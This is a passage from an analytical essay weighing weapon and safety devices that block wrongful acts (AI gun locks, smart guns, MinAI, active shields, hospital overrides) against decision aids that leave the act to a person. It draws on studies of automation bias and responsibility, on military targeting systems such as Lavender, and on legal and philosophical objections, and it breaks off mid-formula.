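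### A gun lock that reasons about ethics

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, make a much more ambitious proposal, for AI that can lock guns. They imagine how it could have changed the mass shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. The AI has information about the rifle in the attacker's car and what he may lawfully do with it. In the parking lot, it rules out self-defence and locks the rifle. If he then attacks people with a knife, police officers can shoot him, because the AI that controls their guns permits the shot.

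The lock starts from a theory of why killing is wrong, which is that it cuts off every goal the victim still had. Written in logic, the rule has the form

$$\Phi \rightarrow \mathbf{O}(a, \neg\alpha).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the claim that if person $a$ performs the act $\alpha$, an innocent person will lose the ability to pursue any goal. It follows that $a$ ought not to perform $\alpha$. To apply the rule, the software needs a definition of preventing someone from reaching a goal. One person prevents another only if the first knows what the second wants and intends to do, and takes an action knowing that it will block this.

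The AI then looks for an exception under the doctrine of double effect, an old principle that philosophers use to justify self-defence. The version in the paper allows an act with bad effects if

- the act is not forbidden in itself;
- its net benefit exceeds a set threshold;
- the person intends the good effects and none of the bad ones;
- the bad effects are not the means to the good ones;
- the person would rather not have had to act at all.

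If the AI can prove that the shot is wrong and can't prove an exception, the gun stays locked.

The fourth condition is hard to apply to a police shooting. Philosophers have long argued about whether the means of saving the bystanders is the attacker's death or only stopping him. The AI's answer would depend on how a programmer had written down the facts.

Bringsjord and colleagues ran two simulations with an automated theorem prover called ShadowProver. In the first, an attacker aims at innocent people, and ShadowProver proved in less than a second that the gun must lock. In the second, an officer can kill the attacker to save four members of law enforcement, and ShadowProver took 3 seconds to prove that the gun must not lock. Both simulations ran on an Apple laptop without special optimisation.

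Newswise reported that the simulations showed how "in only 2.3 seconds" the AI could perceive a person's intent and surroundings and, if necessary, stop the gun from firing. That figure does not appear in the paper. The times in the paper measure how long the prover took to derive a conclusion from formulas the researchers had supplied, which already included the attacker's intention. The 2.3 seconds may be another proof time, but nothing in the paper supports treating it as the reaction time of a device that watches people.

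The proof times themselves raise a problem, because the exception took more than three times as long to prove as the prohibition. If the lock stayed on until the AI had proved the exception, an officer facing a gunman would have to wait three seconds to shoot. A faster computer might fix that, but the AI would still need to know people's intentions, which aren't visible the way a red cross is. Bringsjord and colleagues list intentions among the things a guarding AI must be able to know.

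They also want the AI to follow ethics rather than only the law, so that it works in places whose laws differ greatly from standard Western ethical theories. This weakens the argument from plainly wrong acts, because someone must decide whose ethics to install. According to Newswise, Bringsjord also wants machines to replace some police officers altogether, which would be automation and go well beyond blocking harmful acts.

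### Limited-target firearms

Zaid Al-Ali proposes a "limited-target firearm" in *Should Guns Be Able to Say No?* (Verfassungsblog, March 2026), published after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The gun would use AI to prevent its user from firing at certain categories of "blatantly illegal" target, but would leave all other decisions to the user. Al-Ali thinks it could help prevent both school shootings and massacres of civilians in war.

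He argues that such guns are now feasible because precision-guided firearms can already track a target and help the user hit it. But the user picks that target, and a gun's ability to track it is little evidence that the gun could work out whether the person in its sights is a civilian.

Al-Ali argues for experiments rather than an immediate law, and would move towards a legal requirement in stages. Governments would first fund research, give these guns preference in purchasing, set liability rules that encourage development, and run regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules. If the evidence showed that the guns were effective and reliable, legislators could eventually require the feature in every newly made firearm, civilian or military.

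Galliott and Scholz think existing law could help bring MinAI into military weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons, and the official commentary extends this to modified ones. Adding MinAI to a weapon would therefore trigger a review, and MinAI could become a recommended standard through these reviews. Galliott and Scholz would also share the software and training images openly, partly so that poorer countries could afford the feature and partly so that people would find its weaknesses.

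### Locks that check the user

The best-known device for blocking a grave act is the permissive action link, which prevents anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite it as support for the idea that states can credibly lock weapons, but they also point out that it constrains the individuals who handle a weapon, not the military as a whole. Once authorisation arrives, the weapon can be fired at a missile silo or a city, because the lock cannot recognise a wrongful act.

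"Smart guns" apply much the same idea to handguns. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026), an annual review for the state government, found three on sale in the United States as of June.

| Gun | How it recognises the user | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Biofire Smart Gun | Fingerprint or face | From $1,499 |
| Lodestar LNK9 | Fingerprint, PIN and Bluetooth | $994.99 |
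| Free State Firearms Sentry | A ring with a radio tag | $1,895 to $3,495 |

The Biofire gun has a fingerprint sensor in the grip and an infrared face sensor at the back of the slide. The gun unlocks as soon as either sensor recognises the user (Luke C., 2026, *Biofire's Fire-By-Wire 9mm Smart Gun*). The Lodestar needs charging every day, or every five days in a "deep sleep" mode. In April 2026, Free State Firearms announced that a sheriff's office in Texas had begun using the Sentry when transporting prisoners. None of the three companies discloses sales, and no major gun maker has announced plans for a smart gun.

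These guns could prevent one of the tragedies on Galliott and Scholz's list, in which a thief kills people with a police officer's handgun, but they would not stop a school shooter who uses his own gun.

It is unclear how often these guns fail. Dawn's *Smart gun operating on facial recognition goes on sale in US* reported that at a 2023 demonstration, a Biofire prototype stayed locked for a stranger but twice failed to fire for the company's founder, Kai Kloepfer. A second prototype worked as planned. WHYY's *The first smart gun with facial and fingerprint recognition* describes another test in which the gun fired for Kloepfer and stayed locked for a reporter. Kloepfer told TheGunMag that some pre-production guns fired hundreds of rounds without a malfunction, while others malfunctioned once per magazine. Biofire did not ship guns to customers until August 2024, and those may well be more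 reliable.

A handful of shots can't show whether a smart gun is reliable. To show with 95% confidence that a gun fails its owner less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 successes in a row, because $0.999^n$ falls to 0.05 when $n$ is about 3,000. The Maryland board knows of no independent evaluation of smart guns since 2013. New Jersey's Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission's *Performance Standards and Qualifying Criteria Resolution* (2023) requires a smart gun to be "reasonably resistant" to firing by anyone but an authorised user, but sets no numerical threshold.

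### Active shields

Patell and Guest also discuss a much older idea for locking weapons according to the situation. In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in constraints on offensive use. One version could fire only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest think a country with such weapons might reassure rivals who feared that its advances in AI would let it destroy them.

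The constraint only prevents first strikes, and only by the weapons that have it. Rivals would therefore need evidence that these weapons made up a large enough part of the arsenal, that the owner couldn't remove the constraint, and that it wasn't secretly building ordinary weapons. The sensors would also have to resist deception by both sides, since the owner could fake an attack to unlock its own weapons and an enemy could hide a real attack to keep them locked. Each side would push for unlocking conditions that it secretly knew how to manipulate.

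A location limit is easier because the device would only have to determine its position. A missile could, for example, disable itself whenever it entered a rival's airspace. Patell and Guest think rivals could agree on this more readily than on a definition of aggression. MinAI's stored map of hospitals would likewise be much easier to verify than its ability to recognise surrender.

As of late 2026, the available weapon locks check the user or the user's authorisation. Locks that would check the target or the situation exist only as proposals and simulations.

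| Device | What it checks | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive action link | Whether someone has authorised the launch | In use |
| Smart gun | Who is holding it | On sale |
| Ethical governor | Prohibitions, obligations and expected damage | Simulated missions |
| Bringsjord and colleagues' gun lock | Whether the shot is ethically permissible | Two simulations |
| MinAI weapon | Unexpected protected people, places or symbols | Concept |
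| Limited-target firearm | Whether the target is in a forbidden category | Proposal |
| Active shield | Whether an enemy has attacked | Concept |

Athena AI, a military system that Stephen Bornstein described to the engineering magazine *create*, classifies civilians, surrendered troops and hospitals. But it only shows the soldier which of them not to target, so it is a decision aid. None of the proposals for checking targets includes a measured error rate for a real weapon.

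### Attackers who find another way

An attacker whose rifle won't fire can use a different rifle, a knife or a car, but Al-Ali argues that a safety measure should be judged on the total harm it prevents. People fit steering-wheel locks, for example, even though a determined thief can tow the car. He adds that most crimes arise from impulse or opportunity, so a small obstacle prevents many of them. Similarly, a frightened soldier may shoot at a shadow, but if the rifle locks because the shadow is a child, the soldier is very unlikely to draw a pistol and kill the child deliberately.

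The steering-wheel lock is an analogy. The claim about impulsive crime refers to criminology but cites no study, and the claim that negligence and accident account for a "massive percentage" of civilian casualties also cites none. The case of the frightened soldier is still persuasive, because that soldier never wanted to kill a child and has no reason to look for another weapon.

The case is much less persuasive for school shootings. By Al-Ali's own account, the Tumbler Ridge attacker used ChatGPT as a confidant while planning the attack. Someone who plans an attack has time to find an older gun, which a requirement for newly made firearms would not affect.

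Bringsjord and colleagues consider the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris, where the killers used modified rifles smuggled from Slovakia. No lock on new guns would have stopped them. Bringsjord and colleagues argue that the AI need not be in the gun. In a city full of sensors, it could detect armed men on their way to an attack and find some other way to stop them. This is a thought experiment, and its drawback is that it replaces a lock on a weapon with surveillance of everybody in the city.

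### Misread targets and blocked defenders

Al-Ali admits that poor light, an odd posture or a partly hidden body could cause a gun to misidentify its target. He argues that society already accepts imperfect automation when it does more good than harm, and cites self-driving cars and laws that require automatic emergency braking. Regulators can assess those technologies by counting crashes per mile, but no one has counts of correct and mistaken blocks for a limited-target firearm, so nobody can yet say whether it would do more good than harm.

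Another of his precedents is the gas valve that won't fit the wrong cylinder. It shows that regulators will mandate a hard stop when the hazard is serious. But a gun would have to recognise a person, whereas a valve only has to match a shape, and even that went wrong at the hospital in Kumamoto.

Galliott and Scholz cite two experiments on deliberate deception. In the first, a team put marks resembling wear and tear on stop signs, and a neural network classified every one as a 45-mph speed limit sign. Another team repeated the test with a detector, a network that must first find the sign in the whole scene, and it recognised the stop signs every time. Galliott and Scholz conclude that the first result depended on perfectly cropped images and would be hard to reproduce from varying distances and angles. This is evidence that one attack is hard to carry out, but the tests used road signs rather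 than red crosses. Galliott and Scholz call for more research, and Patell and Guest wrote eight years later that machine learning systems were still vulnerable to such attacks.

Bringsjord and colleagues address people who need to shoot in their second simulation, where the lock correctly lets an officer fire. But the prover had information identifying the murderer. When two armed people aim at each other, each gun's camera will show someone pointing a weapon, and the images may look much the same.

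Al-Ali would use the accepted purposes of guns, including self-defence, hunting and sport, to guide how far the restrictions go. Those purposes are hard to translate into categories of target. A police gun that would never fire at a child would be useless against a 15-year-old gunman, and one that would not fire inside a school would disarm officers responding to an attack there. Portnoi and Shen's encrypted keys could exempt those officers, as long as the keys hadn't expired.

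The case for MinAI is stronger here, because commanders can usually reconsider a planned missile strike, whereas a person drawing a pistol in self-defence may have about a second to act. But blocking a strike could endanger soldiers who were counting on it. Many lawyers and ethicists also hold that whether a target is lawful can depend on human judgement of the circumstances, which no list of forbidden objects can capture.

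### False emblems

If weapons reliably spared anything marked with a red cross, commanders would have a reason to paint red crosses on their ammunition stores. International law prohibits this as *perfidy*. Galliott and Scholz acknowledge that many combatants break the law, but they argue that an emblem is conspicuous, so aerial surveillance could notice a new one and staff could ask the Red Cross whether it was genuine.

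Their more important reply is that the weapon responds only to *unexpected* protected objects. If the strike planners already know about the red cross and judge it to be false, they can set the weapon to expect it, and the system logs the decision for later review. But a false emblem that the weapon first encounters in flight will still protect the ammunition.

Planners can lift MinAI's block before launch, though nobody can override the missile's abort at the last moment. An officer who wants to destroy a hospital can list its emblem as expected. MinAI would therefore mainly prevent mistakes, such as hitting the train that nobody knew was coming. It would do less to prevent the war crimes that Al-Ali hopes to stop, though it would create a record of who had approved them. That may be the right trade-off for an army that intends to obey the law, but MinAI is a more modest device than the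 phrase "weapons that refuse to fire" suggests.

Authentication might distinguish real emblems from false ones. *A next generation protective emblem* proposes a marking that sensors could detect on several frequencies, with encryption and authentication to deter misuse. It would also aid recognition, since painted crosses are hard for a weapon launched from far away to detect. It would not help an unregistered clinic or a wounded soldier without a transmitter.

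### Removing the lock

An owner who dislikes the lock can try to remove it. Bringsjord and colleagues propose building the ethical controls into hardware that nobody can alter, though they concede that this "very real challenge" needs a longer discussion. New Jersey requires the technology to be a permanent part of the gun and hard to deactivate.

The evidence so far suggests that people with tools can defeat these locks. Smoking Gun's *Biofire ships first smart guns to customers* reports that hackers found a way around the lock on an earlier smart gun from the German company Armatix. The Maryland board warns that users can bypass mechanical locks by removing or modifying parts, and that someone who tampers with an electronic trigger might make the gun fully automatic. A lock can also make people careless. Biofire markets its gun as one that owners can keep in the open in a living room, and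 the board worries that owners will stop locking guns away. If the lock then fails, a child can reach a working gun.

This matters less when the user wants the device. A parent who buys a smart gun to protect a child has no reason to defeat it, and neither does an army that installs MinAI to avoid accidents. Removal becomes a serious problem when the law forces the lock on people who don't want it, as Al-Ali's final stage would.

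New Jersey has tried something similar. An earlier law would have banned sales of all other handguns three years after smart guns reached the market, according to the New Jersey Assembly Democrats. A 2019 law replaced it. Dealers now have to offer at least one smart gun from a state list, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized ‘smart’ handguns*. Biofire argues that mandates hold the technology back. The Maryland board sees some support for this in its own records, because it had almost nothing to report for years and products began to appear only after the repeal.

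The timing fits, but it is thin evidence because sensors improved over the same years. Gun owners' hostility was also strong enough to stop a large manufacturer before New Jersey passed its original mandate in 2002. In 2000, a boycott nearly bankrupted Smith & Wesson after it agreed to develop smart guns.

Still, a mandate can affect companies long before it takes effect. In KUNC's *First commercially available smart guns are available for sale in the US* (2023), an industry spokesman said that gun makers had never opposed smart guns, only mandates. Kloepfer, whose company had built the most advanced smart gun in the country, said he would not submit it for New Jersey's review because approval might trigger even the weaker law.

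## The case for advice that leaves the act to the person

A weapon can abort a strike on a hospital only because somebody decided beforehand that hospitals are off limits. The designer of any blocking device decides which acts are wrong, and the device applies that decision later, in situations the designer may never have imagined. A gun that locks inside schools, for example, would lock even when an officer needs it to stop a gunman there.

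People who prefer advice think devices that block actions are too rigid for most decisions. Some writers also object on moral grounds that a society loses something when machines make wrongdoing impossible, even if the machines never err. But advice only works if the person uses it well, and the evidence on whether people do is mixed.

### What the person on the spot knows

Designers have often assumed that more automation must mean less human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) traces this assumption to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. In between, it may suggest one option (level 4), carry out its suggestion if the person approves (level 5), or give the person a limited time to veto it (level 6).

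Shneiderman treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions, so a design can have a high level of both. A phone camera sets focus and exposure automatically, but the user frames the picture. The camera can't detect which subject the user cares about, so if it focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can tap the screen to change the focus.

Leaving the act to the person is the idea behind *human-centred automation*. Shneiderman accepts full computer control for airbags, which leave no time for a human decision, and for predictable tasks such as changing gear. Driving as a whole is much less predictable, and he lists special cases such as snow-covered roads, construction zones and police officers directing traffic.

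He also approves of some blocks. He warns against "excessive human control", and his examples of good interlocks include the alcohol interlock and one that lets a pilot engage reverse thrust only when the landing gear detects the ground. Another example combines a block with a free choice: after surgery, some patients control their own pain relief by squeezing a trigger on a pump. Patients choose when to ask for a dose because no body sensor can measure how much pain they feel. They are much worse at judging how much morphine is too much, so an interlock typically makes them wait 6 to 10 minutes between doses and limits the total over one to four hours.

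There is also a legal reason to leave some decisions to people. The International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) covers weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. It argues that commanders and soldiers must judge whether each attack is lawful in its context, and that they remain accountable for that judgement.

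The paper's examples show how much can depend on context. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base becomes a lawful target if he does it to help the enemy, but not if he does it for personal gain. On a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it and fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states regard it as a surrender and others only as a request to talk.

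This is an argument against letting a machine choose whom to attack. It doesn't rule out a device that only withholds fire, because such a device never declares an attack lawful, and the commander must still judge every attack it allows. But the ICRC's examples show how often the device would err. If its sensors can't tell surrender from attack, it will either let soldiers shoot people who are surrendering or stop soldiers from shooting attackers who are about to kill them. A soldier who has watched the last ten minutes is more likely to tell the two apart.

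### How decision aids work

The simplest decision aid is a warning light that comes on when a measurement crosses a threshold. The light gives information even when it is off. Researchers say that people *comply* with a warning when they respond to it, and *rely* on the device when they take the absence of a warning to mean that all is well. A driver may do one without the other, for example by braking at every collision alert but still checking the mirror when there is no alert.

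A warning light looks the same whether it is right 60% or 82% of the time. A likelihood display shows how likely the danger is as a percentage, so the user can tell how much to trust the warning.

Other aids rank the user's options. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe how armed forces have used decision-support systems since the 1970s. Early systems used decision trees that experts built by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from data. The systems combine reports from many sources into a picture of the situation, then generate and rank possible courses of action. A commander can reject the whole list. But Wood and colleagues note that the way a system frames a choice may undermine careful judgement, and a commander can easily overlook an option the system didn't list.

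An aid can also offer a second opinion that the person sees only after forming a first view. This should reduce the influence of the aid's ranking, but it takes more time, and organizations often buy these systems to save time.

### Officers with 20 seconds

*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when it is wrong.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that this is happening in war. Like the ICRC, it says the law requires human judgement in context. But it argues AI advice can degrade this judgement, because users often can't see what data went into a recommendation or how the system reached it.

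Its main example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. According to *+972 Magazine*, Lavender listed tens of thousands of people with suspected links to armed groups. Intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike. They often confirmed only that the target was male, although they knew that the system misidentified some people. At that speed, one officer could approve 1,440 names in an eight-hour shift.

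Other armies also want to move faster. The British army has tested a targeting system called ASGARD, which its backers say can shorten the process from hours or days to minutes. In the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System, combined with Anthropic's language model Claude, to identify priority targets and help select munitions. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that creates its own time pressure can't use that pressure to excuse skipping checks. It calls for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states meet several conditions, including that systems must not produce output faster than their users can mentally process it.

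The Lavender case is evidence that advice can become a formality, but weaker evidence of automation bias. Officers may have approved names in 20 seconds because they trusted the software, or because their superiors wanted more targets. A better display might help with misplaced trust, but it wouldn't change what their superiors wanted. We also can't tell from the reports how many of the same people the officers would have targeted without Lavender. Wood and colleagues caution more generally that criticisms of one military AI system often don't apply to another.

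### Measuring what the person adds

An officer who approves every name is formally in charge but has no effect on the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, put a number on this. If $Y$ is the aid's output and $X$ is what the person does, the person's share of responsibility is

$$\text{Resp}(X) = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}.$$

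Here $H$ is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty defined as $H(X) = -\sum p(x)\log_2 p(x)$. An even choice between two acts has an entropy of one bit, and an act that is certain has an entropy of zero. $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about the person's act that remains once we know what the aid showed. The share is 0 if the person always follows the aid and 1 if the person ignores it.

Even rare disagreement with a light adds a lot to the worker's share. Suppose the light is red or green equally often, and the worker follows it 90% of the time, whichever colour it shows. The worker's share is then 47%. If the worker follows it 99% of the time, the share falls to 8%.

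The measure describes causal influence, which is different from skill or blame. Someone who ignored the light and tossed a coin would score 100%.

Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played factory inspectors. On each trial, a student judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was intact or defective. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights of the two groups overlapped. A red or green light showed how an aid had classified the same item. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. They learned after every trial whether they had been right.

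The task is easier when the two groups are farther apart. The distance between them, measured in standard deviations, is the *sensitivity*, $d'$. The rectangles had a sensitivity of 1 for half the students and 2.3 for the other half, who had a much easier task. Every student worked with two aids. One had a sensitivity of 1 and classified 69% of items correctly, and the other had a sensitivity of 2.3 and classified 87% correctly.

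Douer and Meyer then calculated how an ideal student would combine the two sources. With the harder rectangles and the better aid, the student should reject an item after a green light only if its height is at least seven times as common among defective items as among intact ones. After a red light, the student should accept an item only if its height is at least seven times as common among intact items as among defective ones. Such heights are rare, so an ideal student would nearly always follow the light and have a share of only 12%.

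| Sensitivity of rectangles | Sensitivity of aid | Ideal share | Measured share | Best possible joint sensitivity | Measured joint sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The students came close to the ideal share in most conditions. The exception was students with the harder rectangles and the better aid, whose share was 46% when the ideal was 12%. They reached a sensitivity of 2.0 with the aid, compared with 2.3 for the aid alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light. Another 30 students later did the same task with much the same result. On average, they overruled the light when the height favoured the other answer by less than three to one, but they should have waited until it did so by seven to one.

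The last two columns also show that when the rectangles and the aid were equally informative, students using both did better than either source alone would allow. When one source was much better, even an ideal student could gain almost nothing by adding the other, and the real students fell short of the better source. (Nobody measured how well the students with the easier rectangles judged them without the aid, so their shortfall may have had little to do with it.) The argument that people have information a device lacks is therefore strongest when their information is about as good as the device's. If it is much worse, their freedom to disagree will mostly add errors.

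These students trusted the better aid too little, which is the opposite of automation bias, but both problems can occur. The students could look at each rectangle for up to 30 seconds and received constant feedback on their mistakes, while the officers in Gaza reportedly had 20 seconds and a list of thousands. People don't always defer to machines, and having a person in the loop doesn't always improve the result.

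### False alarms

The later experiment also tested what happens when an aid warns too often. All 30 students had the harder rectangles, and both aids had a sensitivity of 2.3, but one had a much lower threshold for showing red. That aid caught 99.6% of defective items but flagged 65% of intact ones. Its red light came on in 80% of trials and was right only about half the time, while its green light was right 99% of the time.

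The students were almost ideal in giving the red light little weight, but they mistakenly distrusted the green light too. They should have overruled it only when the height favoured "defective" by roughly 100 to one, but on average they did so at less than two to one. As a result, their joint sensitivity with the aid was 1.0, the same as with the rectangles alone, when 1.4 was possible. They rated this aid's ability at 3.6 out of 7 and the other's at 5.9, although the two were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones.

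False alarms can therefore teach people to ignore warnings and also make them stop believing a device when it correctly reports that all is well. The problem is likely to be worse outside the laboratory, because 40% of the items in these experiments were defective and most hazards are far rarer. If one item in a hundred were defective, about 94% of the red lights from even the better-balanced aid would be false alarms.

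A block with the same threshold would be even worse, since it would stop 65% of legitimate acts. With advice, people can at least work around a badly set threshold. Setting the threshold properly would be better, but Douer and Meyer point out that designers and users may have different incentives. A company that fears blame for a missed danger has a reason to make its device warn about nearly everything, because users, not the company, deal with the false alarms.

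### Should anyone be able to do wrong?

Suppose the sensors were perfect. Some people would still object to blocking on the grounds that it takes away a choice.

Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, examines what he calls "impossibility structures", government mandates that make some kind of crime practically impossible for everybody. Ordinary law enforcement tells people they "shouldn't" do something, while these structures ensure they "can't". An alcohol interlock in every new car would count, but one in a convicted drunk driver's car doesn't, because a court's finding about that driver justifies the restriction.

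Rich sees large benefits in making crime impossible. There is no victim, no trial and no prisoner, and the police have no reason to stop innocent people while looking for a culprit. They also can't enforce the law more harshly against one race than another. US courts do not recognise any right to commit a crime.

The last point suggests a reply to the whole objection. Nobody is entitled to be able to bomb a working hospital, so a device that prevents it takes away nothing anyone had a right to. This reply seems correct for acts that really are wrong, but a device that blocks those acts will block others too.

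Rich explains that a device can enforce a speed limit precisely, since speed is easy to measure. Most crimes depend on intent or circumstances that no device can measure perfectly, so a device that blocks them must also block some lawful acts, miss some crimes, or both. Even a speed limit only approximates its purpose, because some drivers could safely go faster. A driver taking a dying passenger to hospital might be right to break the limit, and Rich counts the loss of beneficial law-breaking among the drawbacks of making crime impossible.

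People also have fewer ways to contest a block than a criminal charge. An accused person gets a hearing before any punishment, but someone wrongly stopped by a device has already lost the chance to act. Rich suggests that devices should keep a meaningful record of their decisions and that people should be able to challenge the underlying technology.

In *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling*, Beyleveld and Brownsword argue for a stricter standard for measures that restrict people because of a prediction about what they will do. In their view, the state should have to show beyond all reasonable doubt that the person would otherwise have committed a serious crime, and the person should be able to demand an explanation. They would apply this standard even when a measure covers a whole class of people. If "beyond reasonable doubt" means 95% certainty, the better aid in Douer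 and Meyer's first experiment would not meet it, because its red light was right only 82% of the time.

In a *New York Times* op-ed, summarised in Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, Rich rejects perfect prevention for most crimes because it threatens people's freedom of thought, "even when those thoughts turn to crime." He accepts it for strict-liability offences, which don't depend on what the offender was thinking. His objection would apply to a gun that had to infer its owner's intentions before unlocking. It has much less force against a missile that checks for a red cross, because that check doesn't involve judging anyone's thoughts.

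Rich also worries about privacy, since a device that distinguishes crimes from near-crimes will collect information about both. But a decision aid with the same sensors would collect the same information, so this worry is a reason to restrict what the sensors record in both kinds of device.

### Rosa Parks and the citizens of Athens

Beyleveld and Brownsword use the term *practical preclusion* for removing the option to do something rather than forbidding it. They give particular weight to people who break a rule because they think it is wrong. They cite the writer Evgeny Morozov on Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Alabama in 1955. Parks could refuse only because the system was inefficient. The driver couldn't predict how many white passengers would get on, so he moved the boundary between the sections during the journey, which put Parks's seat in the white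 section. Morozov argues that a bus with sensors and facial recognition would have assigned seats so well that she would never have been in a position to refuse.

The rule Parks broke was itself wrong, so the reply that nobody is entitled to do wrong fails in her case. Whoever controls the device decides what counts as wrongdoing, and a device can enforce a bad law as thoroughly as a good one. A warning would have left Parks free to refuse, and people who break a law openly can show others that it is unjust. Beyleveld and Brownsword conclude that where there is reasonable doubt about a measure, the state should probably use practical preclusion only as a last resort.

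In a thought experiment, the philosopher Shannon Vallor imagines an ancient Athens whose laws guide people so smoothly that they hardly notice. The citizens almost never do wrong, but they can't explain why their actions are good. Vallor worries that people who never have to choose will lose the ability to judge, or never develop it. Rich discusses a similar concern in *When preventing crime stunts moral growth*.

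The objection that people lose moral skill when devices block their wrongdoing is serious if the devices block wrongdoing in general, but weak if they block only a few grave acts. People can learn to be honest and kind without being able to bomb a hospital, and a soldier with a missile that spares hospitals still has to judge every other target. But a commander who gets used to the missile may stop checking for hospitals, including those the missile can't recognise. Nobody in this debate offers a measurement of how much moral skill people lose, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the objection.

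Beyleveld and Brownsword end up accepting some blocks. They consider the 2017 attacks on Westminster Bridge and London Bridge, in which men drove vehicles into pedestrians. An attacker may learn from a trial that he did wrong, but only after he has killed people, whereas a concrete barrier can keep his vehicle off the pavement. They see no reason to reject such measures in principle, as long as people still understand why they exist and the state can justify them morally.

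The barriers are easy to justify because nobody has a good reason to drive along a crowded pavement, and they work without anyone having to predict who will try. The moral case against blocking gets stronger as the rule becomes more controversial or requires more guesswork about the person.

### Who answers for the harm

Any decision aid can be used as evidence in a lawsuit, just as the factory signs Norwood complained about could. Once a device has warned someone, its maker can argue that whatever happened next was the user's fault.

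It is often fair to hold people responsible for ignoring a warning. A driver who hears a clear and usually accurate alarm, has time to brake and chooses not to is responsible for the crash. The case for blaming the driver is much weaker if the alarm has sounded falsely twenty times that morning. Ignoring it may then have been reasonable, and some of the blame belongs to whoever set the alarm's threshold.

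Blame is harder to assign when someone follows bad advice. Under the ICRC's reading of the law, people who plan or carry out an attack remain accountable for judging whether it is lawful. But by Douer and Meyer's measure, an officer who approves everything on the list contributes nothing to the outcome. Holding only that officer responsible would excuse the people who chose the system and allowed 20 seconds for each name. Human Rights Watch warns that the opacity of military AI creates an "accountability gap" that makes it harder for victims to get redress.

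Better aids may also lead people to blame users less. Students in the first experiment rated, on a seven-point scale, how responsible another person would remain when using each aid. The average was 5.9 for the less accurate aid and 4.3 to 5.0 for the more accurate one. If juries thought the same way, they might blame the user of an excellent aid less for an error than the user of a poor one. That would make sense if the user had followed the advice, but not if they had ignored it.

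When a block fails, responsibility depends partly on whether it let a harmful act through or stopped a legitimate one. If a murderer's smart gun fails to lock, the murderer is still fully responsible for the killing, even if the manufacturer was negligent. The situation is different when a careful person depends on the block to catch mistakes. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler, for example, had no reason to think that correcting a typing slip could cause an overdose. Most of the responsibility for that accident lies with the company that left out the hardware interlock.

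When a device blocks a legitimate act, the person who attempted it is usually the least to blame. For example, an officer may rightly try to shoot an attacker, but the gun locks and the attacker kills a bystander. The attacker is responsible for the killing, but the designer, the agency that bought the gun and any legislature that required the lock may have to answer for the failure to stop it. Each can blame the others, particularly if the lock met the official standard.

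Investigators need records to resolve this. Shneiderman recommends detailed audit trails, like the flight recorders that have helped make aviation safer. For an ignored warning, the record should show what the device displayed, how long the person had to respond and how often earlier warnings had been false. For a mistaken block, it should also show who chose the rule and the threshold, since they may have done so years before the block.

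## The case for blocks that can be overridden: hospital trials

Hospital software can block a dangerous order by default but let someone override the block, which is a middle option between refusing the order outright and only warning about it. The override can take more effort as the danger rises. A doctor might have to type a reason when the risk is mild, but phone a pharmacist or get a second doctor's approval when it is serious.

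People who favour this design expect doctors to override mistaken blocks more often than correct ones. A doctor who ordered the wrong drug by accident won't insist on it, but a doctor whose patient needs the drug will make the phone call to have the block lifted. If supporters are right, an overridable block keeps much of the protection of a hard stop and much of the freedom of a warning.

### When an override is selective

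An override is *selective* if people lift false blocks at a higher rate than true ones. Doctors can do this only if they can tell the two apart, usually because they have information the software lacks, for example that the patient has taken both drugs together for years. They must also want the right outcome, since someone who intends to poison a patient can also type a reason for an override.

It also matters how hard the block is to lift. Doctors will override a very easy one out of habit without reading the message, but a very hard one may lead them to abandon good orders or enter false information to get past it. Making the block harder to lift discourages the doctors who care least about going ahead, which helps only if they are also the ones with the bad orders. A confident doctor who is wrong will phone the pharmacist, while a tired junior doctor who is right may give up. Lifting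 the block also takes time, so the patient has to be able to wait.

A hospital's override rate doesn't show whether doctors are overriding the right blocks. Suppose that of every 100 blocked orders, 60 are legitimate and 40 are harmful. At one hospital, doctors override 90% of the blocks on legitimate orders and 30% of the blocks on harmful ones, so 54 legitimate orders and 12 harmful ones go through. At another, doctors override 66% of both kinds, so about 40 legitimate orders and 26 harmful ones go through. Both hospitals have an override rate of 66%, but the second lets through more than twice as many harmful orders and stops more legitimate ones.

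Let $q$ be the share of blocks that are false, and let $o_F$ and $o_T$ be the rates at which doctors override false and true blocks. The share of overrides that are legitimate is then

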